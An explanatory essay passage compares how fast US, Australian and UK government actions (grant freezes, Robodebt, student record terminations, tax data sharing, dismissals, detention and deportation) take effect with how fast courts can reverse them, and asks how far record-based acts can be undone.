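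Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* points out several qualifications to *CASA*. People can still bring a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. According to the online guide *Trump v CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class within two weeks of the decision, and later that month an appeals court upheld a nationwide injunction for a group of states. The Court also left open whether judges can cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Chief Judge Barron later used a related power in that law to protect grant recipients who had not sued.

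Detainees have fewer of these options because an older statute stops lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the main detention and deportation provisions. This is one reason so many detainees have filed their own petitions.

### The functions compared

| Function and case | How fast the act takes effect | How soon a court acted | Who must do something to comply | How outsiders can check | What nobody can undo |
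|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants: 2025 freeze | Within a day of the memorandum | 1 day for a brief pause, 4 days for a restraining order | Agency payment staff | Recipients see whether money arrives | Closed programmes, lost staff |
| Benefits: Robodebt | When the debt notice goes out | 4 years 4 months | Agency staff cancel and refund debts | Recipients check their balances | Years of worry and hardship |
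| Status: student records | When someone changes the entry | About 2 weeks, in Patel's case | An employee with access to SEVIS | Universities see the entry | The termination in the record's history |
| Data: tax addresses | When the file arrives | About 3 months | Everyone who holds a copy | Mostly through logs and sworn statements | What officers have already learned |
| Dismissal: probationary staff | On the date in the letter | About 2 weeks for a first ruling, 4 weeks for reinstatement | The agency, and an employee willing to return | Employees know whether they are working | Abolished posts, new jobs elsewhere |
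| Detention: habeas cases | At the arrest | Days to more than 3 months | Detention staff and arresting officers | Lawyers and families see whether the person is free | Time in custody |
| Deportation: Abrego Garcia | When the plane lands | 20 days after the flight | US officials and a foreign government | Lawyers and families, if they can reach him | Months in a foreign prison |

The times run to a judge's order or, in Patel's case, to his first hearing. People may get nothing back until long after that.

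### Do record-based acts escape the courts by finishing first?

Software can complete a record-based act before the person affected hears of it. Patel had no chance to stop ICE from terminating his record, but the record still existed afterwards, and a judge could have ordered ICE to restore it. Abrego Garcia's deportation took hours instead of seconds, but it was harder to reverse because it left him in the custody of a government that no American judge could command.

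A court cannot undo the results of some record-based acts, even by ordering the original entry corrected. Once the $4 billion in foreign aid expired at the end of September 2025, the agencies could no longer commit it without new authority. Similarly, once the tax service had given ICE an address, it could not reverse the disclosure.

Robodebt lasted for years mainly because few people could afford to challenge it, not because its notices took effect quickly. The student terminations took effect just as quickly, but students soon sued and ICE began reversing the terminations within weeks.

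### Can one entry put everything back?

Restoring a record takes far less work than finding a deported man and flying him home. After HMRC decided to restore child benefit to families with British payroll records, its software restored the payments for thousands of them. A detention centre could not release thousands of people as easily, because each would need belongings, transport and somewhere to go. When ICE released Rigoberto Soto Jimenez in Texas instead of Minnesota, without his identity documents, he spent the night in a shelter and flew home on donated air miles.

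An agency can restore an entry correctly only if it knows what the entry was before. Michigan had recorded thousands of fraud findings, most of them wrong, so its staff had to review them to find out which to reverse. An agency that keeps the old value, the time of the change and the reason for it can undo a bad batch of changes much faster.

Other organisations may also have copied the entry. Suppose a false death record reaches ten banks and agencies, and each independently has a 95% chance of picking up the correction. The chance that all ten do is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The person may have to find the remaining errors himself, when banks or agencies refuse him payments.

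A court can often reverse the records of a physical act even when it cannot reverse the act itself. In November 2025, Judge Brooke Jackson in Colorado ordered ICE to refund the bail of four people it had arrested without warrants, stop monitoring them, and end their deportation cases unless it first obtained a warrant, according to CPR News' *Court demands end to warrantless arrests* (2025). The four had already spent weeks in detention.
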